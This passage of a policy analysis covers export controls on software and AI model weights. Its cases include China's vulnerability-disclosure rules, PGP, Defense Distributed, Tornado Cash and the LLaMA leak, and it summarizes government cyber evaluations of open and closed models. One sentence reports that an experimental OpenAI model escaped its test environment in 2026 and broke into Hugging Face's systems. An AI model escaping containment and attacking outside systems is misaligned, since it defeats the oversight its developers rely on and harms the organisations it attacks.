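Several of these provisions resemble good practice elsewhere. Western researchers, for example, usually give a software maker time, often 90 days, to prepare a fix. The two-day report has no such parallel, because it gives the state details of a flaw while almost every user is still exposed. Katie Moussouris, an American pioneer of schemes that pay researchers to report flaws, worried most that other countries would copy this requirement. She pointed out that collecting unrepaired flaws in one place also creates a target for foreign spies.

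### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The first well-known penalty came within four months. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that developers worldwide build into their software to record events. On 24 November 2021 he told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain it. The ministry heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended its threat-information partnership with Alibaba Cloud. According to Reuters, the ministry would reconsider after six months, depending on the company's internal reforms.

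Alibaba Cloud does not seem to have broken the rules as written. The duty to report a flaw within two days binds a product's maker, and Alibaba did not make Log4j. Duan and Xie read the rules as only encouraging others who find a flaw to report it to the state. The ban on telling foreigners about a flaw does not cover telling the product's maker, and Chen had told the maker. The state-run *China Daily* reported broader grounds for the suspension, including a failure to support the ministry's work effectively (Ma 2021, *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner*).

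The ministry imposed no fine, and the company lost little money directly. But other Chinese companies could see that officials expected to hear early about any serious flaw, whatever the rule's text required. The informal penalty in effect widened the rule, and Cary and Del Rosso conclude from the case that researchers apparently do have to report flaws in other companies' products.

### What became of the flaws

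Cary and Del Rosso compared what Chinese databases published before and after the rules. From 2018 to 2020, one public database, run by the national computer emergency centre, listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which operate factories and power plants. In 2022 it listed ten. Its total for all products also fell markedly. At least one foreign company that complied with the rules told them that it was receiving far fewer reports from China and that the ministry wasn't passing on flaws that others had found in its products.

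The ministry must share the flaws it receives with the police ministry and the emergency centre. The centre gives data to partners including a contractor for the armed forces and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. This shows that the recipients had access, but not what they did with any particular flaw. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and called the rules a "likely" cause, though it had less than a year of data. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future had already found that the MSS had probably held back serious flaws from its own public database while its hackers used them.

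The MSS also gets software flaws from companies that partner with its vulnerability database. By 2023 there were 151 of them, up from 15 in 2016. Adding up the minimum quotas for membership, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The number they actually hand over is secret.

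US trade blacklisting may explain some of the fall in reports from China. The Atlantic Council found earlier that certain firms reported far fewer flaws after the United States blacklisted them, before China's rules existed. The rules may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can see the ministry's reports, they can learn to detect attacks on a flaw before its maker has issued a fix, though Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that the companies have access.

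More recent figures show that the rules have not stopped publication. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted 2,099 published flaws in Chinese companies' products between October 2025 and September 2026, 94% of which were in the international system for numbering flaws. But Chinese companies disclose fewer flaws than American ones, and VulDB, an independent registry, issued 44% of the numbers for Chinese companies' flaws on behalf of researchers. The rules have not changed since 2021, though officials have added to them. In November 2026 the first 18 platforms that collect flaws from researchers signed a pact with the ministry's database on how to handle and publish those flaws, according to TMTPost's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026).

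AI may be reducing the value of a state's collection of software flaws. When flaws were scarce, a state gained a lot by hearing of one first, but AI models now find them in large numbers, and repairing them is the slow part. In August 2026 researchers at a Californian company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. A week after its disclosure, operators had repaired more than a quarter of the exposed servers in the United States and 4% in China, according to InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), which summarises an essay by the journalist Chang Che. One flaw is weak evidence, but the slower repair in China fits a system that rewards companies more for reporting flaws to officials than for fixing them.

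### Who loses when a control catches defenders

The 2013 definition failed because only purpose and the owner's permission separate a defender's use from an attacker's, as with the hospital's vulnerability scanner. Every workable rule since then has depended on something other than the technique. Wassenaar members added criteria for the purpose of the exchange, American officials added criteria for the recipient's identity, and Israel relied on destinations. Chinese officials restricted both attackers and defenders and required them to report to the state.

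Mosk's main study gives a rough measure of what defenders lose without a powerful tool. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a dozen large American organisations a preview of its Mythos model, under terms that excluded every Chinese company. Relative to Chinese technology companies, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as fast as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, although the number exploited did not change. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Anthropic chose the organisations and the Chinese companies disclose under different rules. The direction of the effect is still strong evidence that a rule keeping such a model from everyone would have left many flaws unrepaired.

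Exceptions for defenders work only if the exporter knows who is receiving the tool. A company that sells a penetration-testing product can check whether its customer is a bank or a foreign security ministry, and a company that hosts a model can at least try. Nobody checks who downloads open weights, so officials cannot exempt a hospital technician without also exempting a criminal gang. They can only permit, forbid or delay the release. Even a rule about who may use a hosted model can shut out everyone, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did. China's draft ban on exporting AI tools that write malicious code again defines the control by what the software does, and it will probably raise the same objections that BIS heard in 2015.

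A delay would give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had the model. Even a short delay might matter, since in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, leading Chinese models matched the hacking ability of American models released four to seven months earlier. But during the delay, officials would hold an unreleased model that could find flaws in everyone's software. China's rules give two reasons for caution: an intelligence service may get access to what a regulator collects, and foreign spies have more reason to break into the regulator's computers.

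## Calling back software that has already been published

Delaying a release protects defenders only if officials act before the software is published. In three well-known cases, American officials acted after the files were already online, with seemingly contradictory results. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program spread around the world while prosecutors investigated him. Defense Distributed, a Texas group that published gun files, took them down when told to, but anyone can still find them. Use of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash fell sharply after the Treasury imposed sanctions, although the mixer never stopped running.

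Enforcement involves three tasks. The first is *stopping the developer*, the person or company behind the software, from distributing or improving it. For this, officials mainly need a name and an address. The second is *stopping copies*, so that a newcomer can't find the files. This requires cooperation from every site and every person who has a copy. The third is *stopping use*, so that people who have the files, or could get them, don't run them. For this, officials must be able to see what people do on their own computers, or control something people need in order to run the software.

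### PGP

In 1991 the US Senate was considering a crime bill that urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages in plain text. Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, feared that strong encryption would soon be illegal. He hurried to finish PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files, and in June gave it to friends to distribute. One of them, Kelly Goen, drove around the San Francisco Bay Area uploading the program from a laptop connected to pay phones. He spent a few minutes at each phone, then moved to another miles away, hoping to spread so many copies that officials could not suppress it. People abroad soon had the program.

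The cipher Zimmermann designed for the first version was weak. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped him replace it, and in September 1992 they released version 2.0 from outside the United States. Americans could legally import this version because the rules covered only exports. By then the copies and some of the developers were beyond the reach of American officials.

Customs agents first questioned Zimmermann in February 1993. Federal prosecutors in California investigated for almost three years, then closed the case on 11 January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. Zimmermann said he had never exported PGP himself, and the prosecutors would have had to persuade a court that posting a file on an American site was an export. The investigation probably made PGP more famous.

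Copies of PGP had been crossing borders for six years when volunteers scanned printed books of its source code in 1997. Unlike Goen, they wanted to produce a version that nobody could call contraband. The code filled 12 volumes. The publishers printed a checksum beside each line, a short code calculated from the line's characters, so that the volunteers could find scanning errors. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work.

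No American law limited the use of PGP within the country, but the program was hard to use. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0, only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. This difficulty may have protected the NSA's work better than the criminal investigation did.

### Defense Distributed

In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, led by the law student Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely on a 3D printer. On 8 May the State Department told the group to remove ten sets of files while officials decided whether the weapons export rules covered them. Wilson complied. By then people had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in about two days and copied them to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

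The State Department took two years to rule that it controlled the files. Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to post them while the case continued. An appeals court refused in September 2016, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that files posted during the case would stay online essentially forever even if the group later lost, while waiting would only delay the group if it later won. This is the strongest practical argument for restraining a release before a court has settled the law. It was weaker for the 2013 files, because copies were already available elsewhere, but the group also wanted to post new ones.

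In June 2018 the Trump administration settled the case, agreeing to let the group publish and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its costs. The files went up on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the settlement from taking effect. Pennsylvania's attorney general said people had already downloaded plans for AR-15 rifles more than 1,000 times. Wilson took the files down again and began selling them to Americans by mail.

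In 2019 Judge Lasnik ruled that the State Department had changed its policy without a proper explanation. The administration then moved most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's export list. As part of the move, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to post machine-ready gun files online, an exception to the rule that published software is generally free of export controls. Lasnik blocked the move for these files too, but in April 2021 an appeals court overruled him two to one, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The BIS rule then took effect.

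States have added their own restrictions. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged the law on free-speech grounds, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023.

Officials restrained Defense Distributed, slowly and with one reversal, and the company now offers its files to customers it has verified are American. The restraint did not apply to anyone else. In 2020 a group of mostly anonymous designers published the design for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun whose German designer intended it for Europeans who could not buy gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have since made it in large numbers.

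Someone who downloads a gun design still needs a printer, some skill and ammunition. Many countries punish people for making the gun. In 2014, a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison for printing guns at home. Laws like Japan's work without recalling any files, but they reach only the people the police catch.

### Tornado Cash

Payments on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared public ledger, are visible to everyone. Tornado Cash breaks the link between sender and recipient:

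1. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code.
2. Other users pay in the same amount, so the deposits look alike.
3. Later the user withdraws the money to a new address. She supplies a mathematical proof that her code matches one of the deposits, without revealing which one.
4. A *relayer*, a service that submits the withdrawal for a fee, can hide the link further.

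The pools are *smart contracts*, programs that Ethereum's computers run automatically. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change them, and after that nobody could switch them off.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, barring Americans from dealing with it. Blockworks' *Tornado Cash sanction cooperation was "mixed," NY Fed finds* notes that the government had never before sanctioned a smart contract whose operators do not hold users' money. Officials alleged that people had used the mixer to launder $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*. The $7 billion was about the total that had ever passed through the mixer, and Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the criminal share at around $1.5 billion.

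GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts the same day. Later that month Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins, reposted the code, which he said he used in his teaching, with legal help from EFF. In September the Treasury said that Americans could copy, publish and discuss the code as long as they made no prohibited payments, and GitHub restored it. The removal lasted about six weeks, but anyone who wanted the code could still get it because the pools were still running on thousands of computers.

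The effect on use was much larger. Chainalysis, another tracing company, measured a 68% drop in money entering the mixer in the month after the sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a New York Federal Reserve paper, covered a longer period. The number of transactions and the variety of users fell immediately and stayed lower, which matters because each user hides among the others. But net flows, the money paid in minus the money taken out, later passed their earlier level in most pools.

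Officials had the most influence over the companies between users and the pools. The mixer's website went offline, and companies that connect wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to it. Officials had less influence over the operators who add new blocks of transactions to the ledger. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) distinguishes *builders*, who assemble the blocks, from *proposers*, who choose which block to add. If every builder or every proposer had refused the mixer's transactions, the mixer would have stopped working. Only some refused, so the transactions were delayed but still went through. Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues measured the average wait at 15.8 seconds in August 2022 and 29.3 seconds that November. Ledger Insights reports that the New York Fed's researchers still called Ethereum's resistance to censorship "tenuous", so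 tougher pressure on a few large operators might have done more.

The users officials most wanted to stop were probably the hardest to deter. North Korean hackers moved to another mixer, Sinbad, whose operators held customers' money. Police seized its website in November 2023, and by March 2024 the hackers were using Tornado Cash again. Honest users had more reason to stay away, since they risked prosecution for using a product that had become illegal overnight.

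In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Sanctions law lets officials block foreigners' property, and the judges held that a program is not property if nobody can own it, change it or keep others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business (The Defiant, *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to break sanctions.

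Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. In March 2026 prosecutors nevertheless asked to try Storm again on the two remaining charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison. The judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027 and has not ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). His lawyers cite a Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music. Storm also complains that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

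The dispute is partly about what Storm still controlled. BeInCrypto reports his defence as being that nobody could control the software once it was running, while prosecutors describe a business that he helped to run. Neither argument settles whether someone who publishes a file and does nothing more can be guilty of a crime. The developer of an open-weight model usually also sells a hosted version of it, and so would look more like a business than someone who only publishes a file.

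### Scoring the three cases

The scores below run from 0 (no clear effect) to 2 (mostly successful). They are rough judgements.

| Case | Stopping the developer | Stopping copies | Stopping use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 1: a long investigation, but releases continued from abroad | 0: copies abroad almost at once | 0: no US limit on use |
| Defense Distributed | 2: files removed on request, now for Americans only | 0: over 100,000 downloads first | 1: gun laws punish makers in some countries |
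| Tornado Cash | 2: two developers convicted | 0: code reposted within weeks | 1: fewer users, but the money returned |

Nobody stopped copies of the software from circulating in any of these cases. Officials affected use where they could ban a physical product or threaten an intermediary company. Whether they could do better with model weights depends on whether people need such a company, or scarce hardware, to run them.

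### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies, but it could not stop people from sharing them over BitTorrent.

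Programmers quickly made the weights cheaper to use. By mid-March Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training that model to follow instructions. In July Meta published the weights of the next version for almost anyone to use.

No government had ordered Meta to restrict LLaMA, so the leak is weak evidence about legal enforcement. It does show that a partial release is fragile, because any one of the many people who had the file could leak it.

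### What size changes

The first version of PGP fitted on a floppy disk. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to AKE's *China* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy. At one byte per weight the file takes up 2.8 terabytes. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, a download would take about 62 hours:

2.8 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 224,000 seconds.

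A data centre with a connection 100 times as fast would need about 37 minutes.

Distributing the file is also expensive. A hobbyist who put it on a commercial server that charged five cents a gigabyte would owe about $140,000 after 1,000 downloads. Hosting platforms cover this cost for developers. Without these platforms, people would have to distribute the file among themselves over BitTorrent, which works but is slower and deters casual users. The file's size would not stop an intelligence service, which needs to download the weights only once and can keep them on a single hard drive.

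Running the model is harder than storing it. The weights must fit in the memory of specialised chips, and the best of these hold roughly 288 gigabytes each, so Kimi K3 needs at least ten of them just to load, and more to serve many people at once. Compression can reduce that number but usually lowers quality. Anthropic says that harmless open-weight models cost users nothing except the computing power to run them. A seller can still refuse to supply that computing power, but nothing else.

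Hardware barriers are temporary because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. A dangerous ability that needs ten expensive chips today may run on a laptop in a few years, so a government that relies on these barriers gains only time to prepare.

### Chokepoints after release

In September 2026 Khawam argued that export controls can still work after a developer has published software and lost control of it, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places that most users have to pass through. For very large model weights, these include the sites that distribute the files, the companies that rent out computers, and the chips themselves.

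Hosting sites are the easiest for a government to reach. Hugging Face, the main one, is an American company, and an essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could bind it and the big American cloud companies. The essay proposes mandatory safety reviews that cover open weights, with a ban on any model that fails. Most people who use a very large open model pay a company to run it instead of downloading it. These companies have to advertise which models they offer, so officials could find them easily.

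A Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope would still carry the files. Even an American site willing to remove them would struggle to identify every copy. It can compare a file's *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with those of banned files, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a slightly retrained or compressed copy would not match. To catch such copies, the site would need to compare the weights themselves or test how each model behaves, for many thousands of uploads.

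Cloud companies usually know who their customers are but not which model a customer runs on a rented machine, so rules about customers are easier to enforce than rules about models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule about customers that restricts China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Without such a rule, a Chinese company that could not buy American chips could rent them abroad.

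American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists the main weaknesses of controls on computing: smuggling, uneven enforcement among allies, rivals finding other routes, and the cost to American companies. How firmly the United States will apply the controls is also uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, contrasts strict enforcement with trading controls away in deals with China, and forecasts an outcome between the two.

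Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Export controls can slow a country that needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, but they are much less likely to stop an intelligence service from finding a few dozen to run a model that someone else has published. They also depend on nationality, so a criminal group with a respectable-looking front company in a friendly country could rent the chips it needed. Restricting computing power after release would probably limit how many people use a dangerous model, and how intensively. That matters for a model that helps break into computers, because an attacker with a hundred times the computing power can search a hundred times as much code. It may do little to contain a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because a user might need only a few conversations with it.

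### What a ban would require

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether governments could implement it, and what it would mean for *digital sovereignty*, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on whether the ban forbids companies to host the weights, businesses to use them, or anyone to possess them. Each successive option covers more people and needs more intrusive checks.

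The ideas reported in Washington are among the milder options. Lawfare describes a possible order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and a possible trade blacklisting of Moonshot AI. These would deter large firms with lawyers and reputations to protect, much as the Tornado Cash sanctions did. A company could still run a copy it had already downloaded, unless officials also banned using the models.

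Officials would then need to define the banned model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or to a version of that model hosted in Europe. A broad definition would cover products that contain only traces of the original, while a narrow one would let a company avoid the ban by retraining the model slightly. Customs officers face a similar problem with goods made in several countries, but they can ask for invoices, whereas a file of weights carries no reliable record of its origin.

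A ban under emergency powers would also face a legal obstacle in America. Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using the main emergency economic law to restrict trade in "informational materials", and judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban the Chinese video app TikTok in 2020. A developer would argue that the exemption covers weights, and the arguments would resemble those about whether weights are speech. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law.

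A Tech Policy Press essay quotes Tony Peng, an AI reporter who thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication. The essay responds that most large-scale use does depend on big companies, and that the real gap in a ban is offshore data centres. Both are partly right, because Peng's objection is decisive against a ban meant to keep a file from a foreign government but much weaker against one meant to keep a dangerous service from millions of ordinary users.

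Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed models at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet and many military systems. That history shows the benefits a broad ban might prevent, but it is weak evidence against restricting any one dangerous model, since a release cap would not affect most open models.

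Open weights appeal to other countries partly because no foreign government can switch them off the way the US government in effect switched off Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026. A country that banned open weights would give up some of that independence, and if it tried to enforce its ban abroad, it would be asking other countries to give up some of theirs.

A ban on use would also deprive defenders of useful tools. According to preliminary accounts that the Atlantic Council cites, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own machines.

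## What rivals already offer

Hugging Face's staff could turn to a Chinese model because its developer had published the weights, which no American rule could have prevented. The usual objection to restraining domestic developers is that the people a government wants to keep from a tool can get a similar one from another country. Export lawyers call the extent to which they can do so *foreign availability*.

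### The legal test

In 1977 the U.S. Congress told the president not to control goods that buyers could freely get elsewhere, in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless national security required it. In the current regulations, BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a product has to meet four conditions:

- **Available in fact:** the country in question makes the product or can get it from a third country.
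- **Foreign source:** the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity:** the foreign supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective.
- **Comparable quality:** the product is similar in function, technical approach, performance and service life.

A company that BIS has refused a licence on national security grounds has 90 days to submit evidence that the product is available abroad, such as foreign catalogues, photographs or eyewitness statements. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the company proves its case, the Secretary approves the licence or drops the control, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding. A president who overrides it must negotiate with the supplying governments to end the foreign supply.

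The reasoning behind the test is that a control costs the home company sales to deny the buyer the product. If the buyer can get an equal product elsewhere, the home company loses those sales for no benefit, and the foreign supplier has more money to improve its product. The argument fails if the foreign product is noticeably worse, or if the foreign government agrees to control it too.

Congress has since weakened the rule. The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* repealed the provisions behind the procedure. The new law only says that controls imposed by one country on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective", and advises officials to limit them to specific national interests. BIS's procedure is still in the regulations, but officials probably don't use it much. The list of countries it is meant to keep strategic goods from still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania,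 which joined NATO in 2004.

Open-weight models would easily meet three of the four conditions. Anyone can download them, the developer may be in Beijing, and copies are unlimited. Only comparable quality is open to dispute. But an American developer that wants to publish weights has no refused licence to challenge, because published material is outside the controls, so it has to make the argument to politicians. In the 1990s, software companies also needed evidence that would persuade Congress, because President Clinton had exempted encryption from the procedure.

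### Counting foreign encryption products

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began surveying encryption products in 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) at George Washington University updated the foreign list in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted a call for information to specialist mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, 149 more than about a year and a half earlier.

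The total of 805 foreign products overstates the number of substitutes for strong American products, because only 167 of them, about a fifth, were known to use ciphers that allowed longer keys than the 56-bit DES. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, but they had bought or downloaded only some of the products and did not report a systematic test. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the export rules, paid for part of the work. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which then owned PGP.

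The survey's individual examples are more persuasive than its total. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1998 report by a government advisory committee on Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It got into internet banking because German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within four years it had half the European market, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies, based in Dublin and London, sold a program that gave exported 40-bit browsers 128-bit protection, so customers could keep the American product and buy stronger encryption from a foreign company. Other foreign companies told customers on their websites that American products meant red tape and weak encryption.

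A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than advertised. But customers could not tell, so they sometimes chose those products anyway. The study also found that every major encryption-producing country controlled exports to some extent, but foreign products had spread despite those controls.

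Lance Hoffman's findings went to Congress on 10 June 1999, the day his team published them, and three months later the administration announced that it would drop most limits on key length. *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, by the university's research institute, CSPRI, describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. That is plausible, but the survey's effect is hard to separate from that of lawsuits, a presidential campaign and industry lobbying. Congressional subcommittees had heard the earlier counts in 1993 and 1994, and the rules barely changed. The surveys seem to have helped a side that was already winning. In 2001 U.S. Department of Commerce officials acknowledged that more countries could by then produce highly sophisticated encryption.

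Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise for a different dispute in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. American and British officials were considering whether to make companies build *backdoors*, hidden ways for investigators to read encrypted messages. The researchers collected about 600 products by asking the more than 250,000 readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and found the rest on existing lists and in app stores.

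Schneier and colleagues counted 865 encryption products from 55 countries, of which 546 came from outside the United States. Germany had 112, Britain 54 and Canada 47. About 44% of the foreign products were free, and 34% were open source. The foreign total was lower than in a 1999 survey, and very few products appeared in both, but neither survey was complete. Schneier and colleagues compared quality mainly through the products' marketing material, which is weak evidence of how well the encryption worked.

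They also found that some developers could change countries. Silent Circle, which sold secure phone calls, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it that year, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania each continued a version. A restraint can therefore create foreign availability by driving developers abroad. Moving would be harder for an AI company that depends on billions of dollars of chips in one place, but not for a small team that adapts other people's models.

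Congress did not pass a backdoor law in 2016. Britain passed a law that year under which ministers can order communications companies to be able to remove encryption they have applied, although more than nine tenths of the surveyed products came from outside Britain, from companies ministers could not easily command. The survey therefore had at most a limited effect.

A count of foreign products is less informative for AI models than for encryption. Good encryption is strong enough whoever makes it, so a Swiss product could fully replace an American one. An AI model can always be better, and someone who wants to break into networks will gain from using the best one, so officials need to know how far the best foreign model trails the best domestic one.

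### How far open models trail

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2026 Hedlin listed Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable. The best American models are closed.

The most careful measurements of the gap concern hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, published AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its staff tried to find, for each leading open model, the closed model that performed about as well, and then counted the months between the two releases. They used two kinds of test:

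- **Narrow tasks:** 70 separate problems, from ones that a technical person without security training could solve to ones that usually take ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each problem.
- **Cyber ranges:** simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end without help. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

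On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. On the range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These results give the estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on outside data, put the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

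The estimate of four to seven months covers only how long open models took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and no open model it tested came close to them. The wait for an open equivalent of Mythos could be longer, and its length won't be known until one exists.

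AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the next strong open model, between its launch on 16 July 2026 and the release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how they asked it to write exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

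On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks that an intruder has already entered.

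These comparisons understate what an ordinary attacker gains from open weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Open models also cost less to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each try, an attacker who can afford 22 independent tries has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. More tries would help much less where the model lacks the skill altogether, as Kimi K3 seemed to with the most serious exploits.

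### Signs of a slowdown in November 2026

The gap had been narrowing, but it may now widen. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on anonymous insiders, Z.ai missed its plan to release GLM-5.5 in November, partly because American companies have become better at stopping distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American restrictions on computing could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

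The restrictions, which took effect on 19 November, require a licence to supply American chips to a foreign data centre that would offer Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The German site also cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot fears that Kimi K4 will not appear until mid-2027.

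*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which would only return the gap to about where AISI measured it in 2025. Chinese companies are also adapting. Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

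Foreign availability in AI partly depends on what American companies sell and what American officials allow. A German programmer in 1999 did not need American products to write a strong encryption program, but Z.ai apparently needs answers from American models, and Moonshot apparently needs American chips, to stay on schedule. The United States can therefore make foreign developers lag further behind without restricting its own developers' releases.

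### How much delay a cap can buy

Suppose a company in one state is ready to publish a model's weights, and the state holds the release back for C months. A developer in a rival state will openly release an equivalent model L months after the date on which the company wanted to publish. The public then waits

delay = min(C, L) months,

that is, C or L, whichever is smaller. A 30-day review buys at most one month. A permanent ban buys L months and no more. If the rival has already published an equal model, L is zero and the cap buys nothing.

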